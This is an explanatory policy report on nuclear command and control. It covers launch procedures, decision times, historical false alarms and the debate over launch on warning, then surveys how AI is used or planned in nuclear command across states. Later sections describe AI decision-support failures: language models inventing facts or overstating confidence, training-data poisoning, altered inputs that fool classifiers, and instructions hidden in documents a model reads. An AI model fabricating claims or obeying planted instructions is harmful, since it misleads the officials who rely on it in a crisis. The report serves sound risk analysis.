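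To give an order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves who he is. The command centers hold the codes that unlock the weapons and send those codes to the crews in an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire them. Six of the ten officers could therefore refuse without stopping the launch. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

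Mistakes can also happen in sending launch orders. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### How long the president has

Estimates of the president's share of the half hour range from two minutes to almost ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best. Blair's timeline gives seven, though he wrote in his earlier article that the briefing might last 30 seconds and the decision six minutes or less. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten minutes, including time to absorb the information and review the options. The estimates differ partly because analysts disagree about how long it takes to rule out a false alarm and get the missiles out of their silos.

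All of these figures assume missiles launched from Russia, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in 15. In Blair's timeline, about five minutes pass between the president's decision and the first launch from a silo. To launch the first missile by minute 15, he would have to decide by minute 10, just as his briefing ends. To launch every missile by then, he would have to decide by minute 5, when officers might not have reached him yet. A submarine attack on Washington could also kill him before he gives an order.

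Most paths to nuclear use would be slower. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in other scenarios. A war that had already become nuclear in Europe or Asia might leave them only hours.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia faces similar flight times from American silos, and perhaps 10 to 15 minutes from submarines in the Norwegian Sea. Its published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, so its leaders need not wait for an explosion. Russia has had more trouble than the United States keeping early-warning satellites in orbit. It reportedly had none working for much of 2015 and relied on ground radars, which detect a missile later. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership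 is dead.

China traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The US Defense Department now thinks China is moving toward an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for something close to launch on warning. The department's 2025 report on the Chinese military said that China's satellites could reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center within three or four minutes. That would be about as fast as the American system. Beijing can argue that launching on warning is consistent with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would unknowingly break that promise. For now the policy would apply to few weapons, because China probably keeps most of its warheads in storage.

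India and Pakistan are so close together that the American procedure would be useless to them. A rough formula for the flight time of a short-range missile is:

T = √(2R/g)

Here R is the distance and g is the acceleration due to gravity. New Delhi is about 690 kilometers from Islamabad, so the formula gives a flight time of roughly 375 seconds, or a little over six minutes. The engine burn adds about a minute. On Blair's timetable, the warhead would land before anyone had briefed the leader.

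Neither India nor Pakistan could easily launch on warning from its peacetime posture, since Pakistan is thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles and India stores most of its warheads that way. But after several days of crisis, one or both might have fitted warheads to missiles. A government that cannot react to a launch in time has a reason to act before the launch, or to let commanders in the field decide. Saltini and colleagues add that both countries have concentrated their command centers near their capitals, raising concerns that one strike could disable the command system. Both have a command authority led by the prime minister, but in Pakistan the military's Strategic Plans Division holds the real authority over nuclear matters.

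Every nuclear-armed state keeps much of this process secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems in American NC3, and large parts of that network are classified, as is the president's guidance on when to use nuclear weapons. Even former insiders disagree about simple matters such as how the president would be notified. Kehler describes a formal process, while Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might just call the president's cell phone. Outsiders know less about who besides the Russian president must take part in a launch order, or how China's leaders would give one.

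### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American warning center showed a large Soviet attack. Someone had loaded a test scenario into the live system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked with the crews running the satellites and radars, who had seen no missiles. The Air Force later built a separate site for running tests.

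In June 1980 the displays again showed Soviet missiles, this time because a computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent messages from the warning center to other commands. Bomber crews started their engines, but the number of missiles on the screens kept changing, different command centers saw different numbers, and the sensors detected nothing. Engineers changed the messages and added error checks.

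Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a call in the middle of the night during one of these alarms. The caller reported 220 Soviet missiles, and in a second call Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. He was about to telephone the president, and wondering how to convince a groggy man that the attack was real, when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Blair dates the episode to 1979 but blames a defective chip, which fits 1980 better.

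On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later said he had thought the chances that it was real were about even. He reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite's sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Another officer might have passed the warning on as real, though his superiors could still have waited for the radars.

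On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway on a path like that of a missile launched from an American submarine. It was a research rocket built to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase, reportedly for the first time in an emergency. Within minutes the operators could tell the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some analysts doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch, because relations with the United States were fairly good and nobody had a reason to expect an attack.

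In the first three cases, a different source of information contradicted the alarm. The 1995 case was harder because the rocket was real, so a second radar would have confirmed it. Only its course and the notice that had gone missing could show that it was harmless.

In a 2019 study for the Pentagon, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues emphasize that Americans identified every past false missile warning as false before a president had to decide anything. Officials have since added safeguards. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under President Biden, says in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, that such false alarms are now much harder to produce but still possible.

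Blair thought tracking missile launches had become more difficult. Washington knew a great deal about Soviet missile tests and received notice of launches, but by 2018 American crews were also tracking launches by China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, and some event needed their attention every day. According to Blair, officers had notified presidents several times of an ambiguous threat in progress, which had not happened even in the worst false alarms of the Cold War.

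### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks. All numbers in this example are invented. Even with a detector this good, an alarm is almost certainly real only if an attack was likely enough beforehand.

In a calm period, suppose there is a real attack in one check out of 10,000. Ten million checks would then include 1,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 990 of them. It would also give about 9,999 false alarms in the remaining checks. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

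990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

In a severe crisis, suppose the figure is one check in 100. Out of 100,000 checks, 1,000 would be attacks, and the detector would again catch 990. But now there would be only 99 false alarms:

990 / (990 + 99) ≈ 91%

An alarm from the same detector is far more persuasive when leaders fear an attack. This is sound reasoning if the danger really has increased, but leaders have to guess how likely an attack was before the alarm, and a crisis can raise their guess faster than it raises the danger. Chambers and colleagues list the international situation among the things that help officers recognize a false alarm. It does help in peacetime, but when two countries are already fighting, it makes a false alarm easier to believe.

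A second sensor can greatly reduce the uncertainty if its errors are independent of the first one's. Each alarm from this kind of detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. After one alarm in the calm period, the odds are about 1 to 10. A second, independent alarm raises them to about 98 to 1, so the chance of an attack rises from 9 percent to about 99 percent. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Petrov was in roughly this position, though not in a calm period. With the crisis figures, the lack of a second alarm would still leave a 9 percent chance of attack.

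If the second sensor only repeats the first one's error, its alarm adds no information, and the chance of attack stays at 9 percent. The 1979 test scenario appeared on screens at several command centers, but they all got it from the same source. Even if only one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, two alarms in the calm period would mean about a 49 percent chance of attack, instead of 99 percent.

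The alarm may also not show who attacked, especially if the missile came from a submarine, as in the example of a catalytic war. If officers are 99 percent sure of the attack and 60 percent sure that a particular country is responsible, they have about a 59 percent chance of retaliating against the right country. A third party might also fake the alarm. Chambers and colleagues mention the risk that someone could hack the American warning system and insert false information.

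### The argument over launch on warning

American commanders were interested in launching on warning long before the option entered the official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In a 1968 history, the Air Force's bomber and missile command suggested that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that might strike American missile fields. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the history.

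Chambers and colleagues give the fullest defense of keeping the option to launch missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. Russia might be more tempted to try a disarming strike if it were confident of destroying the American missiles in their silos. Because the United States might fire those missiles first, Russian planners can't count on destroying them and must also fear a hurried response with hundreds of weapons. The president is free to wait, and American policy does not rely on launching early, so Chambers and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a false alarm alone would lead to a launch. They worry more about a president misjudging an enemy's intentions in the middle of a war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* reports that most analysts hold a similar view. Chambers and colleagues also note that a president could make the opposite mistake,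 waiting for certainty while the enemy fires more weapons that the president could have destroyed.

Critics answer that a president may not feel free to wait. George Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic nuclear forces, said the military had built a system that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair called this pressure "jamming" and wrote that it was still normal in exercises after President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning.

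*Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, a guide to the launch process, argues that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch, because most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, where an attack on the silos cannot reach them. Blair estimated that two submarines could fire about 200 warheads, so eight at sea would carry about 800. If the United States rode out the attack, it would lose up to 400 land-based missiles but could still retaliate against Russia, and probably China as well.

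A simple threshold shows how sure a president should be before launching. Suppose the attack has probability q of being real, firing the land-based missiles in time is worth G if it is, and starting a nuclear war by mistake costs L if it is not. Launching makes sense only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means:

q > L/(L + G)

If L is 99 times G, the president needs to be more than 99 percent sure that an attack is under way. In the calm period, two independent alarms raise the probability to 98.99 percent, just short of that threshold. In the crisis, they raise it to 99.99 percent, which easily exceeds it. Launch on warning is therefore most dangerous when leaders have overestimated the chance of an attack or don't know that the two alarms have a common cause.

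Defenders of the option to launch on warning can also cite the submarines, since a president who knows they will survive is under less pressure to fire early. But the safer the submarines are, the less the United States gains by keeping the option. The case for a quick launch is stronger if the attack might destroy the command system, because surviving submarines are of little use if no order can reach them. Chambers and colleagues would make command and communications more robust and keep the option. Blair also wanted more robust command and communications, but he wanted to abolish both launch on warning and the silo-based missiles. Russia and China might find abolition harder to accept, because they keep a smaller share of their warheads safely at sea.

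## Where AI is used or planned in nuclear command

Governments used computers to judge the danger of a nuclear attack and to pass on orders to retaliate decades before large language models existed. Two Soviet systems, RYAN and Perimeter, often come up in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons. Neither is known to have used machine learning, but both relied partly on machines for judgments that militaries may now hand to AI.

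### RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He announced a joint program with Soviet military intelligence to detect the preparations in time. The program was called RYaN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers stationed abroad received lists of signs to watch for, such as lights burning late in defense ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. East German intelligence files describe a catalog that eventually included 292 indicators.

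The KGB also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a 1990 report that became public in 2015. The model set the combined military, economic and political strength of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale, using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. Its designers regarded a score of 60 or 70 as safe. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

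The computer therefore measured relative strength, and Soviet officials had to infer the likelihood of a surprise attack from that measurement. They assumed the Americans would be more tempted to strike a weaker opponent.

Much of the other evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled that his colleagues reported signs that did not alarm them, because Moscow had asked for them. Popular accounts often claim RYAN nearly caused a nuclear war during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The 1990 report took Soviet fears seriously, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that RYAN was still rudimentary in 1983 and that Soviet leaders were not close to panic. No public evidence shows that the computer was connected to Soviet missiles.

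### Perimeter

The journalist David Hoffman described Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was killed, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). He drew on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. In Hoffman's account, the leaders would activate the system in a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the leadership and for sensor readings of light, shock and radiation that indicated nuclear explosions. If both occurred, the crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

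The Soviet military tested this sequence in November 1984 and put the system into service soon afterward. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. His statement officially confirms that the system exists, but not how it works today.

It is not entirely settled whether the Soviet Union built a fully automatic system, as popular accounts claim. Yarynich said that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, but Varfolomei Korobushin, another former senior officer, told an American interviewer in the early 1990s that an automatic system did exist. Yarynich also thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths could wait out an uncertain alarm.

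### Three kinds of software

In rule-based automation, a programmer writes the conditions in advance. A warning system might raise an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set value and moves like a ballistic missile. An engineer can read the rule to see why it produced an alert.

A machine-learning classifier for the same job would need labeled recordings of missile launches, forest fires and sunlight on clouds. Engineers can measure how often it is right on recordings that were not used to train it. But nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so those examples would have to come from test launches and simulations.

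A large language model would more likely work with reports about the alarm than with raw sensor data. Its summary of 50 intelligence messages could contain many separate claims, so it is hard to give the model a single error rate.

Much of the disagreement about whether nuclear command already uses AI comes from differing definitions of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, counts rule-based programs as "classic AI". By that definition, the United States already uses AI to combine early-warning data. The federation thinks the country is probably exploring machine learning as well, but says it is unclear whether anyone is considering language models.

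### The five functions

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The table shows where AI could fit into each.

| Function | What AI would receive | What it would produce | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Maintenance records, readings from equipment, crew and weapon status | Forecasts of failures and lists of ready forces | Maintenance crews and force commanders |
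| Planning | Target data, available weapons, intelligence on defenses | New or revised strike options | War planners |
| Situation monitoring | Satellite, radar and intelligence data | Alerts, missile tracks and threat assessments | Warning crews and analysts |
| Decision-making | Threat assessments and prepared options | Summaries, predicted consequences and recommendations | The president and senior advisers |
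| Force direction | An authorized decision and the state of the communications network | Formatted orders and routes for sending them | Command centers and weapon crews |

**Force management** is the least contentious use of AI. The United States already has software that reports the readiness of its nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, according to Saltini and colleagues. A classifier could add warnings that a pump or circuit is likely to fail. Participants in the federation's workshop saw little danger in this, since a technician can inspect the part before acting.

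**Situation monitoring** already relies heavily on automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. In the American system, software generates an alert when sensor readings exceed preset thresholds. Other programs calculate each missile's path, probable point of impact and the time remaining. Machine learning might recognize patterns across several sensors at once, or separate real warheads from decoys.

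The workshop participants listed rule-based early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, which seems to understate the risk. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began with a misplaced test scenario and a faulty chip, and neither involved anything as complicated as machine learning.

**Planning** traditionally depends on fixed flight profiles and options that staff prepare in advance. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to keep generating and reranking options as new intelligence arrives. For example, former White House official Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that during a nuclear war, software might show planners that an earlier explosion had already destroyed a target, so they need not attack it again. The workshop participants considered planning riskier than maintenance. An AI planner would need large amounts of accurate data about both sides' forces, and much of the information about an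 enemy's forces is guesswork.

**Decision-making** already involves programs that show options and their consequences when time is short. Recommending an option would be a larger step, especially if the recommendation relied on a prediction of how an opponent would react. A language model could write such a prediction fluently even without evidence to support it.

**Force direction** begins after the president has decided. Existing software can compose the authenticated order, and AI might find a way to deliver it through a damaged communications network. Vaddi also raised the more distant possibility that a president might approve a general option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and attack the individual launchers. He said no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy now, but suggested some people might see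 benefits in it in 30 years.

### What the United States has said and bought

Nuclear command is so secret that it helps to grade claims about AI by their source, which may be an official statement, a procurement record, an expert's inference, or unknown. Procurement records, such as tenders and contracts, can show interest in a tool without showing that anyone uses it.

The clearest official statement came in March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes him as seeing opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton also promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

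Six months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's words unless "directly" refers only to formal launch procedures, because Cotton intended to bring machine learning into the wider system. He did not name a program or a date.

Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, told a 2026 conference that the Pentagon was modernizing nuclear command and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll listed these as separate efforts, so his remark does not establish that AI is being integrated into nuclear command.

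Experts disagree about how far the integration of AI into nuclear command has gone. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, the defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear command.

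The evidence that Saltini and colleagues cite for faster progress is mostly indirect. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to let researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia use its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the government to assess the nuclear risks of its own models. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run missile warning or transmit launch orders. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI in a new Navy data link, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. Both claims are expert inferences, and the public record seems to support Scharre and Depp's account better.

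The one relevant procurement record is Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*, which reports that Strategic Command has invited companies and universities to join a research alliance on nuclear command technology. The invitation may lead to AI projects, but it is not a contract for one.

Old equipment also limits how the Pentagon can use AI in the near term. Hays notes that many components were originally analog and that the military is only now replacing them with digital systems. The workshop participants thought much of the American network was not modern enough to run AI immediately.

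Responsibility for the network is divided too. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, senators noted that US Space Command now runs the missile-warning sensors and the software that combines their data, while Strategic Command is still responsible for the integrity of the warning system. Correll supported adding data from "non-traditional" sensors, which could make warnings more accurate. He did not mention AI in that answer, but the extra data would strengthen the case for using it. Space Command, which has no nuclear weapons, could therefore introduce a machine-learning tool into nuclear warning.

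### The other eight nuclear states

| State | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Perimeter was on duty in 2011 | Official statement |
| Russia | AI helps with nuclear warning or planning | Unknown |
| China | The military wants AI across its operations | Official statement |
| China | Military units are seeking language models | Procurement record |
| China | Newer equipment makes AI easier to add to nuclear command | Expert inference |
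| United Kingdom | Humans will keep control even if strategic systems use AI | Official statement |
| France | The armed forces can use language models from Mistral, a French company | Official statement |
| India and Pakistan | Their armed forces are adopting AI for conventional work | Official statement |
| India and Pakistan | AI has a role in nuclear command | Unknown |
| North Korea | An attack on its nuclear command would trigger an automatic strike | Official statement |
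| North Korea | AI would carry out that strike | Unknown |
| Israel | AI helps choose conventional targets | Official statement |
| Israel | AI has a role in nuclear command | Unknown |

Russia has shown an interest in automation beyond Perimeter by developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that Poseidon worries American officials partly because of the risk of accidental use. But a torpedo can navigate by itself without automating the decision to start a war, so Poseidon is little evidence of AI in Russian command centers.

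China publishes much about its military's ambition to make warfare "intelligentized", but almost nothing about AI in nuclear command. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University studied 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI, for work such as intelligence analysis, maintenance and autonomous vehicles. Reuters found in 2025 that the Chinese military was seeking language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its tenders. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has less Cold War equipment to fit new technology into than the United States does. This may make it easier to install AI in nuclear command, but it is not evidence that China has done so.

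The British government promised in 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The wording allows for AI in supporting roles but doesn't confirm that Britain uses it in any. France's agreement with Mistral, which its defense ministry announced in January 2026, also covers the atomic energy commission, whose military division designs French warheads. As with the American laboratories, the division's work is only distantly related to nuclear command.

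India and Pakistan have set up bodies to promote military AI. The short missile flight times between them give both countries a reason to want faster warning, but that doesn't show that either has a program to use AI for it. Israel has acknowledged using an AI system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has never explained how it would control them.

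North Korea passed a law in 2022 requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The wording suggests a system like Perimeter, but it could mean that officers have standing orders to fire. The government also promotes AI-guided drones, but no public evidence connects them to the law, so it would be speculation to say that North Korea has an AI "dead hand".

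### How AI can reach a leader from outside nuclear command

A government that keeps AI out of all its nuclear systems could still receive advice influenced by AI during a nuclear crisis. Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, considers this kind of indirect integration all but certain. He lists Maven, which began in 2017 by using computer vision to find objects in drone footage, among the conventional tools whose results could influence a nuclear decision.

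Suppose a classifier labels several trucks in a satellite image as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst adds this to a report. Another office uses a language model to combine that report with 40 others, and the model writes that the enemy appears to be dispersing its nuclear forces. The summary reaches Strategic Command and the president's advisers, who may not know that software identified the trucks or wrote the summary. If a missile alarm sounds an hour later, they will already be worried.

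In the earlier example of a missile detector, officers thought there was a real attack in one check out of 10,000, so an alarm had about a 9 percent chance of being real. If the summary persuades them that one in 1,000 is a better estimate, they will put that chance at about 50 percent, even though the sensors have not changed and nobody has added AI to the warning system.

Most American nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, which Saltini and colleagues call entanglement. This sharing makes the boundary harder to enforce, because the results of an AI tool installed on a shared network for conventional operations may also appear on screens used for nuclear ones.

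AI also enters nuclear command through efforts to stop missiles before launch, which military planners call "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline. These efforts can include predicting when an enemy will fire and finding equipment to disable beforehand. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a 2026 article based partly on government documents and contracting records, reports that AI is increasingly part of this work. The article's tone is alarmed, and its claim rests on a journalist's reading of those records. Prediction would matter in a crisis because a leader who expects a launch might attack first, before any early-warning satellite has detected a missile.

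Language models are already widely used in military work outside nuclear command. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. Scharre and Depp say AI supported intelligence analysis and planning for the 2026 American operations in Iran. Most of this work is unrelated to nuclear weapons, but the same intelligence agencies and senior officials would be involved in a nuclear crisis.

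A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic involved uses of language models close to missile warning. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Anthropic did not oppose such weapons in principle but argued that the technology was not ready.

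The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon official had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM in a hypothetical attack on the United States. A defense official claimed that Amodei had told the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. The Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

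Neither side's account shows that Claude has ever processed a missile alarm. Specialized tracking software would suit that task better than a language model, which is more likely to be used to summarize reports or compare options for the people in charge. But missile defense and early warning share some sensors, and in an attack both would have to work out quickly what was coming and where it would land. A model approved for missile defense could therefore be used close to the assessment a president would rely on to decide whether to retaliate.

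## How decision support can speed up or distort a leader's choice

Software that assesses a missile alarm in seconds could give a president more time to think. It could also give wrong advice that nobody has time to check, or lead officers to ask the president for a decision sooner.

### Time gained and time spent

In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, officers begin briefing the president nine minutes after launch, and he deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. If better software let the officers start three minutes earlier and he could still decide as late as minute 17, he would have ten minutes instead of seven. But commanders might make the deadline three minutes earlier as well, so that more missiles leave their silos before the warheads land. He would then still have seven minutes, but he would have to decide by minute 14, when radar crews might not have finished confirming the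 attack.

The flight time of the missiles sets a fixed limit on how long a leader has to decide. In a conventional war, the limit depends on how fast the enemy can act, so each side reduces the other's time by speeding up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) expect the United States, Russia and China all to want faster decisions, and warn of a "downward spiral" in the time their leaders have. In one of their examples, a leader hears that a nuclear base is under attack. He believes the enemy's AI-enabled weapons could disarm him within minutes, so he orders a nuclear response before finding out whether the attack extends beyond that base.

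Militaries have so far used AI in conventional war mainly to act sooner. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, to match a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq War. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Officers who learn to use AI to act sooner may bring that habit to a nuclear crisis.

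Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that governments should use AI to give leaders more time to decide, not to rush them. Their choice will depend largely on whether they expect their warheads and command centers to survive an attack, because leaders who fear losing them will be tempted to use the time AI saves to launch earlier.

### How the advice can go wrong

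The table shows six ways in which decision-support software can mislead the people who use it.

| Failure | What goes in | What comes out | Where the process breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar event | Data unlike the training examples | A familiar but wrong label | The software learned nothing about such events |
| False confidence | Ambiguous data | A firm conclusion | The stated confidence exceeds the evidence |
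| Invented fact | Incomplete reports | A summary with a claim that none of them contains | Nobody compares the summary with the reports |
| Deception | Data that an opponent planted or altered | The conclusion the opponent wants | Nobody notices the tampering |
| Shared error | One faulty source or model behind several tools | Several warnings that agree | Officers count copies of one mistake as separate evidence |
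| Missing option | A request to rank military responses | A list of strikes | Waiting and talking never enter the ranking |

Engineers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks, so they have to test classifiers on simulated ones. If a classifier catches all 1,000 simulated attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence (by a common rule, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests). The limit applies to real attacks only if they resemble the simulated ones.

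Software trained on peacetime data can also misinterpret an action. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a massive cyberattack, which the software might treat as grounds for nuclear retaliation. But in a war that had already killed thousands of people, an enemy that chose a cyberattack over a missile strike might be trying to de-escalate. Similarly, if a headquarters lost contact with several sensors, the software might report a likely attack when the cause was a technical fault.

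Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that the shortage of data pushes developers toward large language models, which do not need recordings of past attacks. Specialists doubt that these models can give sound advice under pressure.

Confidence is hard to check for the same reason. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 90 percent of the days when they forecast a 90 percent chance of rain, but nobody can do this for forecasts of nuclear attack. Ambiguous words add further confusion. In another example from McDonnell and colleagues, a leader asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely", and the software answers yes because it puts the probability just above 50 percent. If the leader takes "likely" to mean 80 percent, he may put his forces on alert over an attack the software rated only slightly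 more likely than not.

Language models can also invent facts. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest tracing the consequences with an event tree, a method from nuclear power safety that multiplies the chances of failure at each step. Suppose software invents a threat ten times a year. Other systems fail to correct one case in 100, operators who check the original sensor data miss one in 100 of those, and a leader launches in one in 1,000 of the cases that reach him. The yearly risk of an accidental launch is then:

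10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The risk is one in a million, but it rises to one in 20,000 if the operators assume that the other systems have already checked the data and miss half of the remaining cases. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how much the risk depends on each check actually being done.

An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. It might corrupt a system's training data (data poisoning) or alter what a trained system sees, for instance by painting a missile launcher so that a classifier labels it a truck. It could also hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that large models are so opaque that such tampering could spread unnoticed.

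Some evidence suggests that governments would try this. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave some teams of officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system, and many of those teams used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this ability chose to launch a nuclear attack. A state probably has more reason to hide its own forces from an opponent's software than to fake an attack, since a fake attack could bring real retaliation. The main exception is a third party trying to start a catalytic war.

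Shared errors are dangerous because people usually trust a conclusion more when several sources agree on it. Suppose three intelligence offices use the same language model to summarize different reports, and the model tends to describe any movement of missile launchers as preparation for war. An adviser who reads all three summaries will think that the offices independently reached the same conclusion. Errors can also pass from one program to the next. If software that tracks enemy forces mistakenly flags a routine movement as important, a second program that works correctly but relies on that result may give leaders a false warning.

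Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This would limit the damage from one bad dataset, but none of the datasets would contain a real nuclear attack, so all the algorithms could still fail in one. Leaders would also need evidence that no algorithm has processed, such as the original radar readings.

A list of options can mislead a leader even if every fact in it is correct. Suppose a planning program ranks responses by the number of enemy targets they would destroy. Waiting and telephoning the enemy's leader both score zero, so they come last no matter how doubtful the warning is. The ranking changes if the score also counts the harm from a mistaken launch. In the earlier launch example, a mistaken launch did 99 times as much harm as a timely one did good. If the chance that the attack is real is 90 percent, launching scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9. Waiting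 scores zero and comes first. The president's current book of strike options has a similar gap, but his advisers can fill it. McDonnell and colleagues worry that leaders and staff who routinely rely on AI for options will lose the habit of coming up with their own.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgment.

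Trusting automated systems too much or too little has contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame the established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

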